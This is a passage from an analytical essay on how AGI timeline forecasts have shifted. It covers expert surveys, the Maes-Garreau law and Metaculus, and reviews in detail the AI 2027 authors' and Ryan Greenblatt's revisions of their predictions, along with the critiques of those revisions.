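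The cluster is still there after the correction, but it looks weaker. The overall share is again 36%, but over a fifteen-year window instead of a ten-year one. The "others" don't show the cluster.

The correction came too late for the 2014 follow-up, which repeated the original claim and added that the standard deviation was almost the same for experts (26 years) and non-experts (27 years). That comparison relied on the same incorrect division between the two groups, so neither paper is evidence that expertise makes no difference.

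Armstrong and Sotala also make a general case for distrusting experts on this question that doesn't depend on the spreadsheet. It draws on psychological research into when expert judgement can be trusted. Experts do well when a task repeats and they quickly find out whether they were right, as project managers do when they estimate how long projects will take. They do badly when the task is unique and feedback is slow or missing. People who predict when AGI will arrive get no feedback until it arrives or their date passes, which may be after they retire.

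The 2014 paper adds two historical cases. In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed a summer project at Dartmouth College. They thought that ten people could make a significant advance in two months on problems such as getting machines to use language, form concepts and improve themselves. Few people knew more about computers, and Armstrong and colleagues judge that their proposal would have seemed the most reliable estimate available, but it was badly wrong. Ten years later Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in computing, correctly predicted that the optimism of 1965 would fade too. Two famous cases can't establish a rule, but in these two the forecasters' credentials would have been little help to an onlooker at the time.

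### Just in time for the forecaster

Another theory is that forecasters choose dates to suit their own lifespans. Kevin Kelly, an editor of the magazine Wired, named this the Maes-Garreau law in his 2007 essay *The Maes-Garreau Point*. He defined the "point" as the latest date at which a prediction can come true while the person who made it is still alive. Under this law, most favourable predictions about future technology fall on or before that date.

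The evidence for the Maes-Garreau law was an anecdote about a talk. Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, had noticed that some of her colleagues hoped to escape death by copying their minds into computers. For a lecture in Austria in 1993, she collected public predictions of when this would be possible and compared each date with the year the predictor would turn seventy. Her colleague Rodney Brooks later wrote in a book that the two years matched for every predictor. Maes did not write up the talk or keep the data. The law is also named after the journalist Joel Garreau because he had noticed a similar hope attached to other technologies.

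With a researcher's help, Kelly collected predictions of the Singularity, the moment when AI surpasses people and the future becomes impossible to imagine. Half of the predicted dates fell within the predictor's lifetime, assuming the predictor lived to 100. This is weak support for a law about "most" predictions, especially with such a generous assumed lifespan, and Kelly says he had not researched many other predictions to confirm it.

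His check and Maes's talk also concern different claims. The weaker version of the law is only that people predict the technology will arrive within their own lifetimes. A thirty-year-old who expects to live to eighty satisfies it by naming any date in the next fifty years, so we learn almost nothing about why she chose that date. The stronger version, which Maes reported, is that predicted dates cluster just before the predictor's expected death. If so, older people should name nearer dates, about a year nearer for each additional year of age.

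Kaj Sotala tested both versions on the database of 95 predictions, assuming that everyone lives to eighty. He could use 65 of them, because either the predictor's age was on record or the predicted date was so late that the predictor would obviously be dead by then. The predicted date for human-level AI fell within the predictor's lifetime in 31 cases and after it in 34. When he counted only each person's earliest prediction, 19 of 46 fell within the predictor's lifetime. Even the weaker version fails here, since fewer than half of the predictions fit it.

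The stronger version of the claim, that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, also has little support. For a smaller set of 37 people, Sotala calculated the gap between the predicted date and the expected year of death. The gaps ranged from 41 years before death to 184 years after it, and only six were within five years either way. Armstrong and Sotala later did the same with 55 predictions and found that twelve, or 22%, were within five years. If the predictions had been spread evenly over the sixty years around the predictor's expected death, about nine, or 17%, would have been that close.

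AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* found a correlation of -0.017 between a predictor's age and the predicted number of years until human-level AI in a later version of the dataset. The stronger law requires a clearly negative correlation, and this one is practically zero. Differences in age account for about 0.03% of the variation in the predictions.

Maes may still have been right about the people she studied, but nobody can check because the data are gone. AI Impacts points out that copying a mind into a computer would save the forecaster from death, whereas human-level AI would not do so directly. A wish to survive could therefore distort predictions about copying minds without affecting predictions about human-level AI.

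AI Impacts also treats the law's failure as evidence that wishful thinking does not strongly drive AI predictions. This is reasonable evidence about the fear of death, but that is only one source of wishful thinking. Marcus complained that short timelines help companies raise money, and comparing forecasters' birthdates would not detect that motive. The law is even less relevant to forecasters who expect AGI to end in catastrophe, since Kelly's version covers only favourable predictions.

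### Four surveys of AI researchers

A repeated survey is a better test of the constant horizon than a collection of old quotations, because it puts the same question to a similar group of people each time. AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times about "high-level machine intelligence". AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines this as the point when machines, without help, can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents consider whether it would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest survey, gives the year by which researchers as a group saw a 50% chance:

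| Survey | Year of 50% chance | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 years |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 years |

AI Impacts published the last of these surveys in September 2026, when the answers were about 21 months old. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, gives 2060 instead of 2059 for the 2022 survey, which doesn't change the trend.

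Researchers' predicted distance to human-level AI has shrunk from 45 years to 18. The date in the 2024 survey was 2042, but it would have been 2069 if the distance had stayed at 45 years.

The passage of time alone can make a median forecast drift later, but it can't explain why this one moved earlier in three surveys running. The news about AI must have been strong enough to offset eight years without human-level AI and still bring the date forward by nineteen years. This suggests that researchers kept expecting too little progress, as Todd also found of AI experts.

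Some of the movement may come from changes in who answered. The first two surveys covered researchers who had published at two conferences, and the 2023 survey expanded this to six publication venues. For the 2024 survey, AI Impacts wrote to nearly 20,000 addresses, received 2,052 replies and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. Portfolio reports that the survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less in the venues where AI Impacts found its names. The leaders of those companies generally expect faster progress than other experts, so a fuller sample might well have given an earlier date.

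The wording of the question makes a much larger difference than any of this. AI Impacts asked some researchers about the full automation of labour, meaning that for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than people. In the 2024 survey, the 50% date for that was 2098, 56 years later than the date for high-level machine intelligence. It's hard to see how both answers can be right, because machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people could also do every occupation. AI Impacts says it is unclear why the gap is so large, though differences in the definitions and in how the questions are put may explain part of it.

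The surveys can't really settle which date AI researchers believe, but they are more informative about how the forecasts have changed. Although the two survey questions produce dates half a century apart, both dates have moved earlier. The date for full automation moved from 2164 in the 2022 survey to 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in 2024.

The published dates also depend on how analysts process the answers. AI Impacts asks some respondents for the year by which a milestone will have a given probability of having happened, and others for the probability that it will have happened by a given year. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that each respondent supplies three pairs of years and probabilities. The analyst must then fit a smooth distribution to each person's three points and combine all the distributions into one. Both steps call for judgement,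 so a date like 2047 depends partly on the statistical method. Such choices could easily account for the two-year shift between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, but less easily for the twelve-year shift in the next survey.

Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, describes a newer and much weaker survey, an online poll of 103 researchers by the publication Cybernews in October 2026. About 22% said that AGI already exists, and another 24% expected it within two years. The poll defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, which is far less demanding than doing every task better and more cheaply. The sample is too small and the definition too different for the poll to be a fifth row in the table. It still complicates measuring the distance to AGI, because about a fifth of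 respondents would have put that distance at zero.

### Two years away, for a year

One recent series of forecasts does look like a constant horizon. Metaculus, a website where members of the public post and update forecasts, has a long-running question about when "weakly general AI" will arrive, which it defines by a list of specific tests. Between August 2025 and July 2026, the median forecast date stayed about 20 to 25 months away.

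A constant hazard rate of about 30% a year would produce this result. The milestone's failure to arrive in those eleven months favours a skeptic who gave it a 1% chance each year, but only by about 1.4 to 1. If the milestone still hasn't arrived after five years and the median is still two years away, the evidence will favour the skeptic by nearly 6 to 1.

However, most people who expect weakly general AI within two years expect it because AI systems keep improving, so their predicted date should have moved later by less than a year for each year that passed. Instead, it kept pace with the calendar, which suggests either that progress on those particular tests disappointed the forecasters or that the group of forecasters changed. People join and leave Metaculus, so its median can shift even if no one changes their forecast.

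### Forecasters who kept one date

A few forecasters have instead named the same year for a very long time. Armstrong and Sotala quote the most famous of them, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, calling his prediction that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029 "key (and consistent)". A machine passes this test if a human judge cannot tell its conversation from a person's. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, has kept his median for AGI at 2028 for well over a decade. Kurzweil's date was thirty years away in 1999 and is three years away at the end of 2026. Each year without AGI brings both forecasters one year closer to being shown wrong, which is what critics of the constant horizon say they want.

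However, a forecaster may need new evidence to justify keeping the same date as years pass without AGI. Suppose that at the end of 2010 she spread her belief evenly over the years from 2011 to 2045, which put her median in the middle of 2028. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, her median over the remaining years is 2036. To keep saying 2028, she needs evidence that moves her median eight years earlier, which rapid progress in AI might well supply. She could also keep 2028 without new evidence if she had originally given the years through 2026 almost no probability. Her forecast would then be unusually narrow and easy to refute. Or she might have stopped checking her forecast. Someone who knows only that she has repeated 2028 for sixteen years cannot tell which explanation is right.

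Kurzweil at least made many other predictions. Armstrong and colleagues had volunteers assess the ones in his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and found the results surprisingly good. They also found Kurzweil's own assessment of his record very inaccurate, which they thought cast some doubt on his later predictions.

Kurzweil's predicted date of 2029 also fits the Maes-Garreau law. He was born in 1948, so if he lives to eighty, as Sotala assumed when checking the law, he will die within about a year of that date. A famous example like this can keep people citing the law even though the data contradict it.

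### Whose predictions get counted

The database of 95 contains only predictions that someone published and someone else later found. Both steps favour striking predictions. A researcher who thinks AGI is fifty years away has little reason to write an article saying so, and an editor has little reason to print it. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that experts who publish their predictions may differ from the mainstream of their fields, although they could point to only one piece of evidence for this, from 1973.

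The choice of which forecasts to quote can make AGI seem always the same distance away, even if no forecaster changes their date. Suppose fifty forecasters each name a different year between 2001 and 2050 and never revise it. Every January, a journalist looking for an exciting prediction quotes whoever named the year after next. In 2001, 2010 and 2040 alike, readers will learn that AGI is two years away, and they will reasonably but wrongly conclude that forecasters keep moving the date. Most of the forecasts will fail, but by the time each one does, the journalist will be quoting a different forecaster.

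The same selection makes forecasters who kept one date look better than they should. Kurzweil and Legg are well known partly because their years have not passed yet. Someone who predicted 2010 just as consistently is now listed in a database with a failed prediction. J. Storrs Hall wrote in 2011 that AI would be replacing scientists and other thinking professionals within a decade. Few people now mention his forecast, because 2021 passed without that happening.

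Surveys reduce this problem by asking people who would never have volunteered a date, but they don't remove it. Nine out of ten researchers invited to the 2024 survey did not answer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that surveys of AI researchers may over-represent people who are optimistic about their field. Surveys also can't show who changed their mind, because each round reports on a new group of respondents. Finding out whether forecasters push their dates back as those dates approach requires following the same people from one forecast to the next.

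## How did the authors of AI 2027 revise their dates?

The AI 2027 forecasters pushed their AGI dates back by several years during 2025, then brought them forward in 2026. By November 2026, they expected AI to take over AI research in 2027. Few forecasters have left as full a record of their views, which includes their dates, the models behind them and grades for their own predictions.

The scenario came out in April 2025. In it, AI systems take over the programming at a leading AI company early in 2027 and are far beyond human abilities by the end of that year. The authors have used four milestones since then, and a date for one can't stand in for a date for another:

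- A superhuman coder (SC) could match a company's whole programming staff if every programmer were as good as the best one, worked thirty times as fast and came in thirty copies.
- An Automated Coder (AC) is good enough that an AI company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This somewhat weaker milestone replaced the superhuman coder in December 2025.
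- A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.
- Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) matches or beats the best human experts at nearly every kind of cognitive work. This is what the authors now mean by AGI.

### The record

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland have the longest records in the group. Each date below is a median reflecting the author's overall judgement, which may differ from his model's output.

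| Milestone | Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI (TED-AI) | April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| AGI (TED-AI) | July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| AGI (TED-AI) | November 2025 | around 2030 | 2035 |
| AGI (TED-AI) | January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| AGI (TED-AI) | April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |
| Superhuman coder | April 2025 | – | 2030 |
| Automated Coder | December 2025 | – | mid-2032 |
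| Automated Coder | January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| Automated Coder | April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| Automated Coder | August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | August 2026 | end of 2028 | about 2030 |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | November 2026 | 2027 | 2027 |

The AGI dates for April 2026 are approximate because *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports only that those medians moved about a year and a half earlier. In November the authors gave no median for TED-AI, but put the chance that it would arrive before 2028 between 35% and 65%.

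The year in the scenario's title was closer to a mode (the single most likely year for AGI) than a median. Neither man's median was 2027 when the scenario appeared, and Lifland has since recalled that most of the authors' modes were then around 2027 or 2028.

The AI Futures Project also traces Kokotajlo's AGI median back to 2018, when it was about 2070. It fell to about 2050 in early 2020, to 2030 that November and to 2027 by the end of 2022, after he had joined OpenAI. He kept 2027 for more than two years, then moved to 2028 two months before the scenario came out. The early entries are rough, because the project inferred each of the first two from a single probability, that of human-level AI by 2040. The project's chart of AGI medians also mixes milestones to some extent. The entry for November 2020 is a forecast of a "point of no return", and one for 2023 is about the automation of 99%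 of fully remote jobs. The entries since April 2025 are much more consistent.

### What the newspapers compared

In the nine months between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for AGI moved later by about two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half. The passage of time alone would have moved a median by nine months under a constant hazard rate, or eighteen under Laplace's rule, so both men had clearly changed their views.

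Several newspapers made the change look larger than it was or attributed it to the wrong person. The AI Futures Project says that the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror compared the old mode with a new model's output from "median parameters". To produce that output, the modeller sets every uncertain input to its median and runs the model once. The result can differ considerably from the median of many runs in which the inputs vary. The Washington Post also compared the old mode with Kokotajlo's new medians.

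The same four papers attributed the date on the model's website to Kokotajlo, but the site was using Lifland's inputs, and all of Lifland's dates were later than Kokotajlo's. In an extreme version of this mistake, a reporter would subtract the scenario's 2027 from Lifland's AGI median of January 2035 and write that Kokotajlo had pushed back his AGI forecast by eight years.

The project wrote to the newspapers. One replied, denying that anything was wrong. The website stated whose inputs it was using, but the project has since made Kokotajlo's the default, which suggests it recognized how easily readers could misread it.

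### A curve that hardly needed its data

The April 2025 dates drew on a model of time horizons. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, defines a system's time horizon as the length of task it completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In June 2025, titotal (2025), a pseudonymous computational physicist, examined the project's code in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* and found that part of the forecast barely depended on how capable AI systems were at the time.

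The model began with AI systems that could do 15-minute tasks with 80% success, and with a horizon that doubled every four and a half months. The forecasters gave about 40% of their probability to a curve on which the doubling time stayed the same before any help from AI. They gave about another 40% to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The doubling times on that second curve form a geometric series:

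4.5 + 4.5 × 0.9 + 4.5 × 0.9² + … = 4.5/0.1 = 45 months

On this curve, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite by then from any starting point. Lifland thought that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years. If a working year is 2,000 hours, that is about 16 doublings from 15 minutes, which take 37 months. Starting from 15 nanoseconds, a horizon 60 billion times shorter, delays the superhuman coder by eight months, to just under 45 months.

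A Reddit user ran the full simulation with a starting point of 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival date was still the middle of 2026, but the median was 2035, far later than the 2027 or 2028 that the model gave with the real starting point. The current data therefore affected the median, because much of the probability lay on other curves, but hardly affected the most likely date. This is a problem for AI 2027 because the scenario is set near the year its authors considered most likely.

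titotal raised several other problems:

- The supposedly exponential curve was also faster than exponential, because the model let AI speed up AI research on every curve. Run backwards, the equation for this implied that progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022. Nikola Jurkovic, one of the forecasters, had put the speedup from AI tools at 3% to 30%.
- A second model, which the authors preferred, was supposed to start from a curve fitted to scores on RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research engineering. The code did not use the fitted curve. It used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves.
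- A graph that the authors had shared widely as a picture of their forecast did not come from either model.
- METR had only 11 data points. titotal fitted two curves to them about equally well, and one reached an infinite horizon by 2030 while the other reached a few months.

Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They agreed that the graph did not represent the model and apologised for it. They also dropped one of their arguments for the superexponential curve, because titotal had shown that it supported the opposite conclusion, if it supported any. But they kept their main conclusion that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. They said that even someone who ruled out the superexponential curve but accepted the rest of the model should give this more than a 10% chance. They thought forecasters had to use judgement where data were missing, and they challenged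 critics to build something better.

*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* gives AI 2027's authors some support, arguing that titotal demands too close a match with past data in several places. I think the authors are right that nobody could forecast AGI from data alone. But a model whose important inputs come from judgement mostly reflects what its authors already believed. Those beliefs are worth knowing if the authors are good forecasters, but a graph of a fitted trend makes them look like stronger evidence than they are.

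Lifland later added that the corrections to the model might move the median significantly. In July 2025 he moved his AGI median from 2031 to 2033, citing these corrections and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down.

### The December 2025 model

The project then built a new model. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) compares the two using Lifland's median inputs. The old model, with its superexponential curve, gave January 2027 for a superhuman coder, and the new one gave December 2031. The project divides the five years roughly like this:

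| Cause | Delay |
|---|---|
| New estimates for various inputs | 1 year |
| Less help from AI before it can do all the coding | 2 years |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Counting the computing power that experiments need | 1 year |

Only about seven months of the revision came from observing that 80% horizons had grown more slowly than expected. About three years came from fixes to the model, and most of the remainder came from lower projections of growth in computing power and staff. The old model had inadvertently assumed that improvements in AI software would not get harder to find, and a bug had exaggerated how much AI would help researchers along the way.

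The authors found real errors and explained them, so the revision doesn't fit the critics' picture of a forecaster who loses his nerve as the date approaches. It is still uncomfortable. If corrections can move a forecast by about three years after only seven months of new events, the evidence never constrained the earlier date very tightly.

Kokotajlo mostly deferred to the new model, although it conflicted with his intuition that the Automated Coder could not be more than five years away. He also listed in advance what would change his mind. He would shorten his timeline if horizons kept growing at their current pace or faster, or if AI revenue at least quadrupled in 2026, and he would lengthen it if revenue only doubled. He thought benchmark trends would more likely than not slow within a year or two.

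One of his remarks is harder to defend. He wrote that he had private information pointing to shorter timelines "in expectation" and expected to move his dates earlier once he learned more. If he meant that his probabilities would rise on average, he should have raised them at once, by conservation of expected evidence.

### Grading the scenario

Because AI 2027 contains dated numerical predictions, its authors could compare the speed of real progress with the speed in their scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) did this for each numerical prediction in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. In February 2026 they estimated that progress overall was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and they judged most of the descriptive predictions to be on schedule.

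The accuracy of individual predictions varied widely. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. But its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, a level that AI companies in the scenario reached in June.

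The 65% depends on how the authors averaged. When they averaged within each category of prediction first, the overall pace was between 58% and 66%. When they weighted every prediction equally, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. For example, suppose that five benchmark predictions run at 90% of the expected pace and one prediction about research speed runs at 20%. The mean of the six predictions is 78%, the mean of the two categories is 55%, and the median prediction is 90%. The authors prefer to average by category, which stops a subject from dominating merely because they made many predictions about it, but also lets one slow prediction count as much as five faster ones.

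In the AI 2027 scenario, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, about 23 months after publication. It would arrive in July 2027 at 84% of that pace, or in July 2028 at 58%.

The authors also had to decide which version of their forecast to grade against. METR's 80% horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the authors' 2025 model that matched the scenario's speed, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve in their published graph. That curve was wrong, as they had conceded to titotal, but it was the prediction readers saw, so a strict grader would use 0.66.

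By July 2026 the authors had raised their estimate of the overall pace to about 75%, and in August they gave a range of 70% to 90%. The August figure is not fully comparable with the earlier ones because they had removed some of the oldest predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, where the SWE-bench forecast had done badly. They also conceded that the scenario's account of mid-2026, in which China centralises its AI projects, was less accurate.

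In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that benchmarks make the AI 2027 scenario look more accurate than it is. Using data on how OpenAI uses AI in its own research, he finds that between June and October the length of real tasks done with 80% success grew far more slowly than AI 2027 predicted. Because he objects to the benchmarks themselves, better scores on them would not answer his objection.

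### A lower bar for the Automated Coder?

In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo and colleagues gave four main reasons. METR had released a new version of its horizon measurements. Newer AI systems, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had continued the fast trend. Both forecasters had cut their estimates of the current doubling time from five and a half months, Kokotajlo to four and Lifland to four and a half. Kokotajlo had also reduced the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

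That last change left the definition of the milestone the same, though it looks suspicious because a forecaster who wants an earlier date can always get one by requiring less. An Automated Coder is still an AI that a company would choose over its own engineers, and the horizon is only Kokotajlo's guess about what METR score such an AI will have. If an AI system with a short horizon proves more useful at work than he expected, he has learned something about how METR's scale relates to usefulness.

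Cutting the required horizon from three years to one also explains only part of the shift. If the horizon doubles every four months, it takes 6.3 months to triple, so the cut makes the date about six months earlier, out of a total shift of roughly a year and a half. The effect is smaller if the doublings are speeding up. Lifland's median moved at least as far, and the post reports no such cut for him.

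I still have two reservations. Kokotajlo gave no rule connecting the performance of Opus 4.6 to a threefold cut in the requirement, so nobody can say what performance would have made him raise it to nine years. In December he had not known whether the Automated Coder would need a horizon of one month or a hundred years. Those two figures are ten doublings apart, or about three and a half years of progress at his new rate. He also counted Opus 4.6 three times, as a new data point, as evidence for a faster doubling time and as a reason to require less.

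By August the authors were unhappy with the horizon requirement. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that it was unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. They added two other methods. One extrapolates AI revenue, and the other, their favourite, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies.

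In its simplest form, the uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. Uplift minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. The fuller model also includes AI speeding up AI research, and his overall median was November 2027.

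This method is much more sensitive to present conditions than the superexponential curve of 2025, but nobody knows current uplift very well. A METR study measured an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought these figures were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees reported about 4 in a survey. With Kokotajlo's other two inputs unchanged, a starting uplift of 1.04 gives a date of spring 2030, and a starting uplift of 4 gives autumn 2027.

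All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him somewhat more confident. I would not put much weight on the agreement, because he chose the inputs to all three, and the authors admit that they may have unconsciously preferred numbers that confirmed their views.

### Wrong in the fast direction

The model failed less than three months later. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of a figure that high by November. If a rival forecaster had given it 20%, the result would favour their forecast over Kokotajlo's by at least 5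 to 1.

How badly the model failed depends on whether the 1.7 times acceleration figure is right. METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration between 1.3 and 3 times, and Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports.

If the estimate is roughly correct, it also counts against the December 2025 revision. The largest reason for that delay was that, in the new model, AI had less effect on AI research before it could do all the coding. The authors estimate that this effect is now five months ahead of the original scenario. The earlier 2025 model was closer, but partly because of a bug, so its authors deserve little credit for that.

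In November they used several methods to move their date for the Superhuman AI Researcher to 2027. Simple extrapolations of recent trends gave dates from July 2027 to the middle of 2028. They also took the failed model and kept only the simulated futures that showed an acceleration of 1.7 in November 2026. The median of these was February 2027. The median was later when they also required an acceleration of 1.2 in May, because the growth between the two dates was then less steep.

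This filtering is reasonable if the model correctly describes how AI progress works but some of its inputs are wrong. It is less convincing if the description itself is wrong, because the few simulated futures that pass the filter may have reached 1.7 for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the failure but could not reach a firm conclusion.

The blogger TheZvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agrees that timelines should be shorter but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He complains that many forecasters were correcting an earlier failure to update, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been reporting faster internal progress for months. His complaint is reasonable, because the authors had noted in April that researchers they respected at AI companies expected automated research sooner than they did, and had given this little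 weight. Anyone who could have guessed roughly what METR would find should have updated their forecasts before METR reported it.

### The name on the scenario

Critics object that a forecast called AI 2027 will persuade people that its authors expect AGI in 2027, regardless of what is in the appendices. titotal notes that the scenario spread as a gripping story backed by impressive research, though none of its authors had a median as early as the story's dates. The title did not change when the authors' medians later moved to 2030 and 2035.

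The authors reply that they never claimed to be confident about the dates. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when they began the first draft in January 2024, and 2027 was close to the modal year when they published. They have added a paragraph about their uncertainty to the foreword. A scenario has to be set in some year, and changing its dates afterwards would have undermined the grading of its predictions.

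I accept the argument for leaving the old text alone, but defending its dates as the mode, or most likely outcome, has a weakness. AI 2027 builds its story from repeated judgments about what was most likely to happen next. As one commenter noticed, this method produces dates that are too early even for a mode, because delays are usually skewed toward long ones. Suppose a story has ten independent steps, each following a gamma distribution (a skewed curve) with a most likely length of two months and an average of four. Adding up the most likely lengths gives 20 months, but the most likely total is 38.

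Like the original title, the headline of the November update makes the authors seem surer than they were. It states that the intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, looks likely in 2027 "after all". In the forecast itself, a Superhuman AI Researcher is likely that year, but at least one author gives TED-AI only about a 35% chance.

### The four questions

The authors have announced nearly all of their revisions, and since April 2026 they have done so in regular posts. The clearest exception was in June 2025, when they replaced the model on their website without telling anyone. Lifland apologised after titotal noticed.

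They have also conceded mistakes, often in more detail than their critics asked for. They admitted that the 2025 model ignored diminishing returns and contained a bug, and in November they explained why its successor was wrong. They have been slower to accept that their presentation misled people. In a January post, they accused the newspapers of substantial errors but admitted that the old medians had not been prominent.

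They have followed one definition of AGI fairly closely since 2025, but they have changed the milestone they emphasise from the superhuman coder to the Automated Coder and then to the Superhuman AI Researcher. These changes haven't consistently made the milestone easier to reach. The Automated Coder is easier to achieve than the superhuman coder, so comparing the dates for the two understates how far the forecast slipped in 2025. The Superhuman AI Researcher is harder to achieve than the Automated Coder, so the November forecast is bolder than the August one, even though Kokotajlo's median for the emphasised milestone was 2027 both times.

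Most of the revisions came with something new to test. Kokotajlo's December 2025 list is the best example. In April, after the horizon trend had continued at its fast pace, he moved his dates earlier, as the list committed him to do. By Lakatos's standard, the April revision has done better than the revision towards later dates, which has done poorly so far because the slowdown Kokotajlo thought probable had not appeared by November and progress seemed to be accelerating.

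In the August forecasts, Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive by April 2030, so its absence then would count heavily against his forecast. Lifland gave the same probability for its arrival by October 2070.

In August the authors also made all their forecasts conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible. They had been unclear about this before, though some of them had been assuming it all along. The condition is sensible for people who want governments to slow AI down and don't want success to count as a forecasting error. It also means that if companies or governments substantially slow development in 2027, and there is no Superhuman AI Researcher at the end of the year, that will not show that the November forecast was wrong.

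## Which other forecasters lengthened their timelines after setbacks?

The clearest case outside the AI 2027 group is Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. At the start of 2025, he thought there was a good argument for very fast progress that year. In August, after OpenAI released GPT-5, he concluded that progress had not been that fast and cut his probability of advanced AI arriving early by almost half. He raised that probability again within eight months.

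His milestone is full automation of AI research and development (AI R&D). He has since described this as the point when firing every human researcher would slow progress by only about 5%.

### Eight hours by August

In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt writes that very fast progress "might have looked like" AI systems reaching a METR horizon of eight hours at 50% success by August 2025. Companies would have achieved this by scaling up reinforcement learning, which trains an AI system by rewarding success, and by getting very large training runs to work well.

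Progress was faster than before, but not that fast. The horizon had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 over the longer record. The acceleration might also have been a single jump when OpenAI released o3, followed by progress close to the old rate. Greenblatt expected the horizon to double every 170 days from then on, reaching two weeks around the start of 2028. Working backwards from that with 40-hour weeks gives a horizon of a little over two hours in August 2025, nearly two doublings short of eight hours.

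He became less confident in a sudden leap but only slightly less confident in steady progress. He lowered his probability of full automation by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. The first change implies that the year's evidence favoured a later arrival by about 1.9 to 1. The second is smaller because he moved half of the probability he took from the years before 2029 to the next four years. If full automation had not arrived by the start of 2029, his old forecast gave it a 33% chance of arriving in the next four years, and his new one gave it 35%.

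In his reasoning about 2029, he thought AI systems would probably have to manage month-long tasks with 80% success by the start of 2028, which would require task length to double every 96 days. He gave that about a 25% chance. He then expected automating research engineering to take substantially more than a year, and automating the rest of AI R&D to take perhaps another three to eighteen months. At the pace he expected, a doubling every 170 days, reaching month-long tasks would alone take four years.

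Suppose Greenblatt had given the fast outcome a one in four chance. He lowered his forecast from 25% to 15% when it didn't happen, so conservation of expected evidence implies that he should have raised his forecast to 55% if it had. The August post gives neither the one in four chance nor the 55%, and "might have looked like" is much looser than proper resolution criteria. Still, he named a result, conceded that it had not happened, and changed his forecast more than three years before the deadline.

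Greenblatt lengthened his timelines because of the trend over the whole year, which included o3, not just GPT-5. One reader asked whether he was overreacting to a single model, since OpenAI may well have built GPT-5 to be cheap to run rather than as capable as possible.

### The reversal

Greenblatt revised his forecast again in February and March 2026, for reasons he explains in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering). He raised his probability of full automation by the end of 2028 from 15% to about 26%. He gave 30% for a slightly easier milestone, AI R&D parity, at which a company would be better off firing all its human researchers than going back to the AI of 2020.

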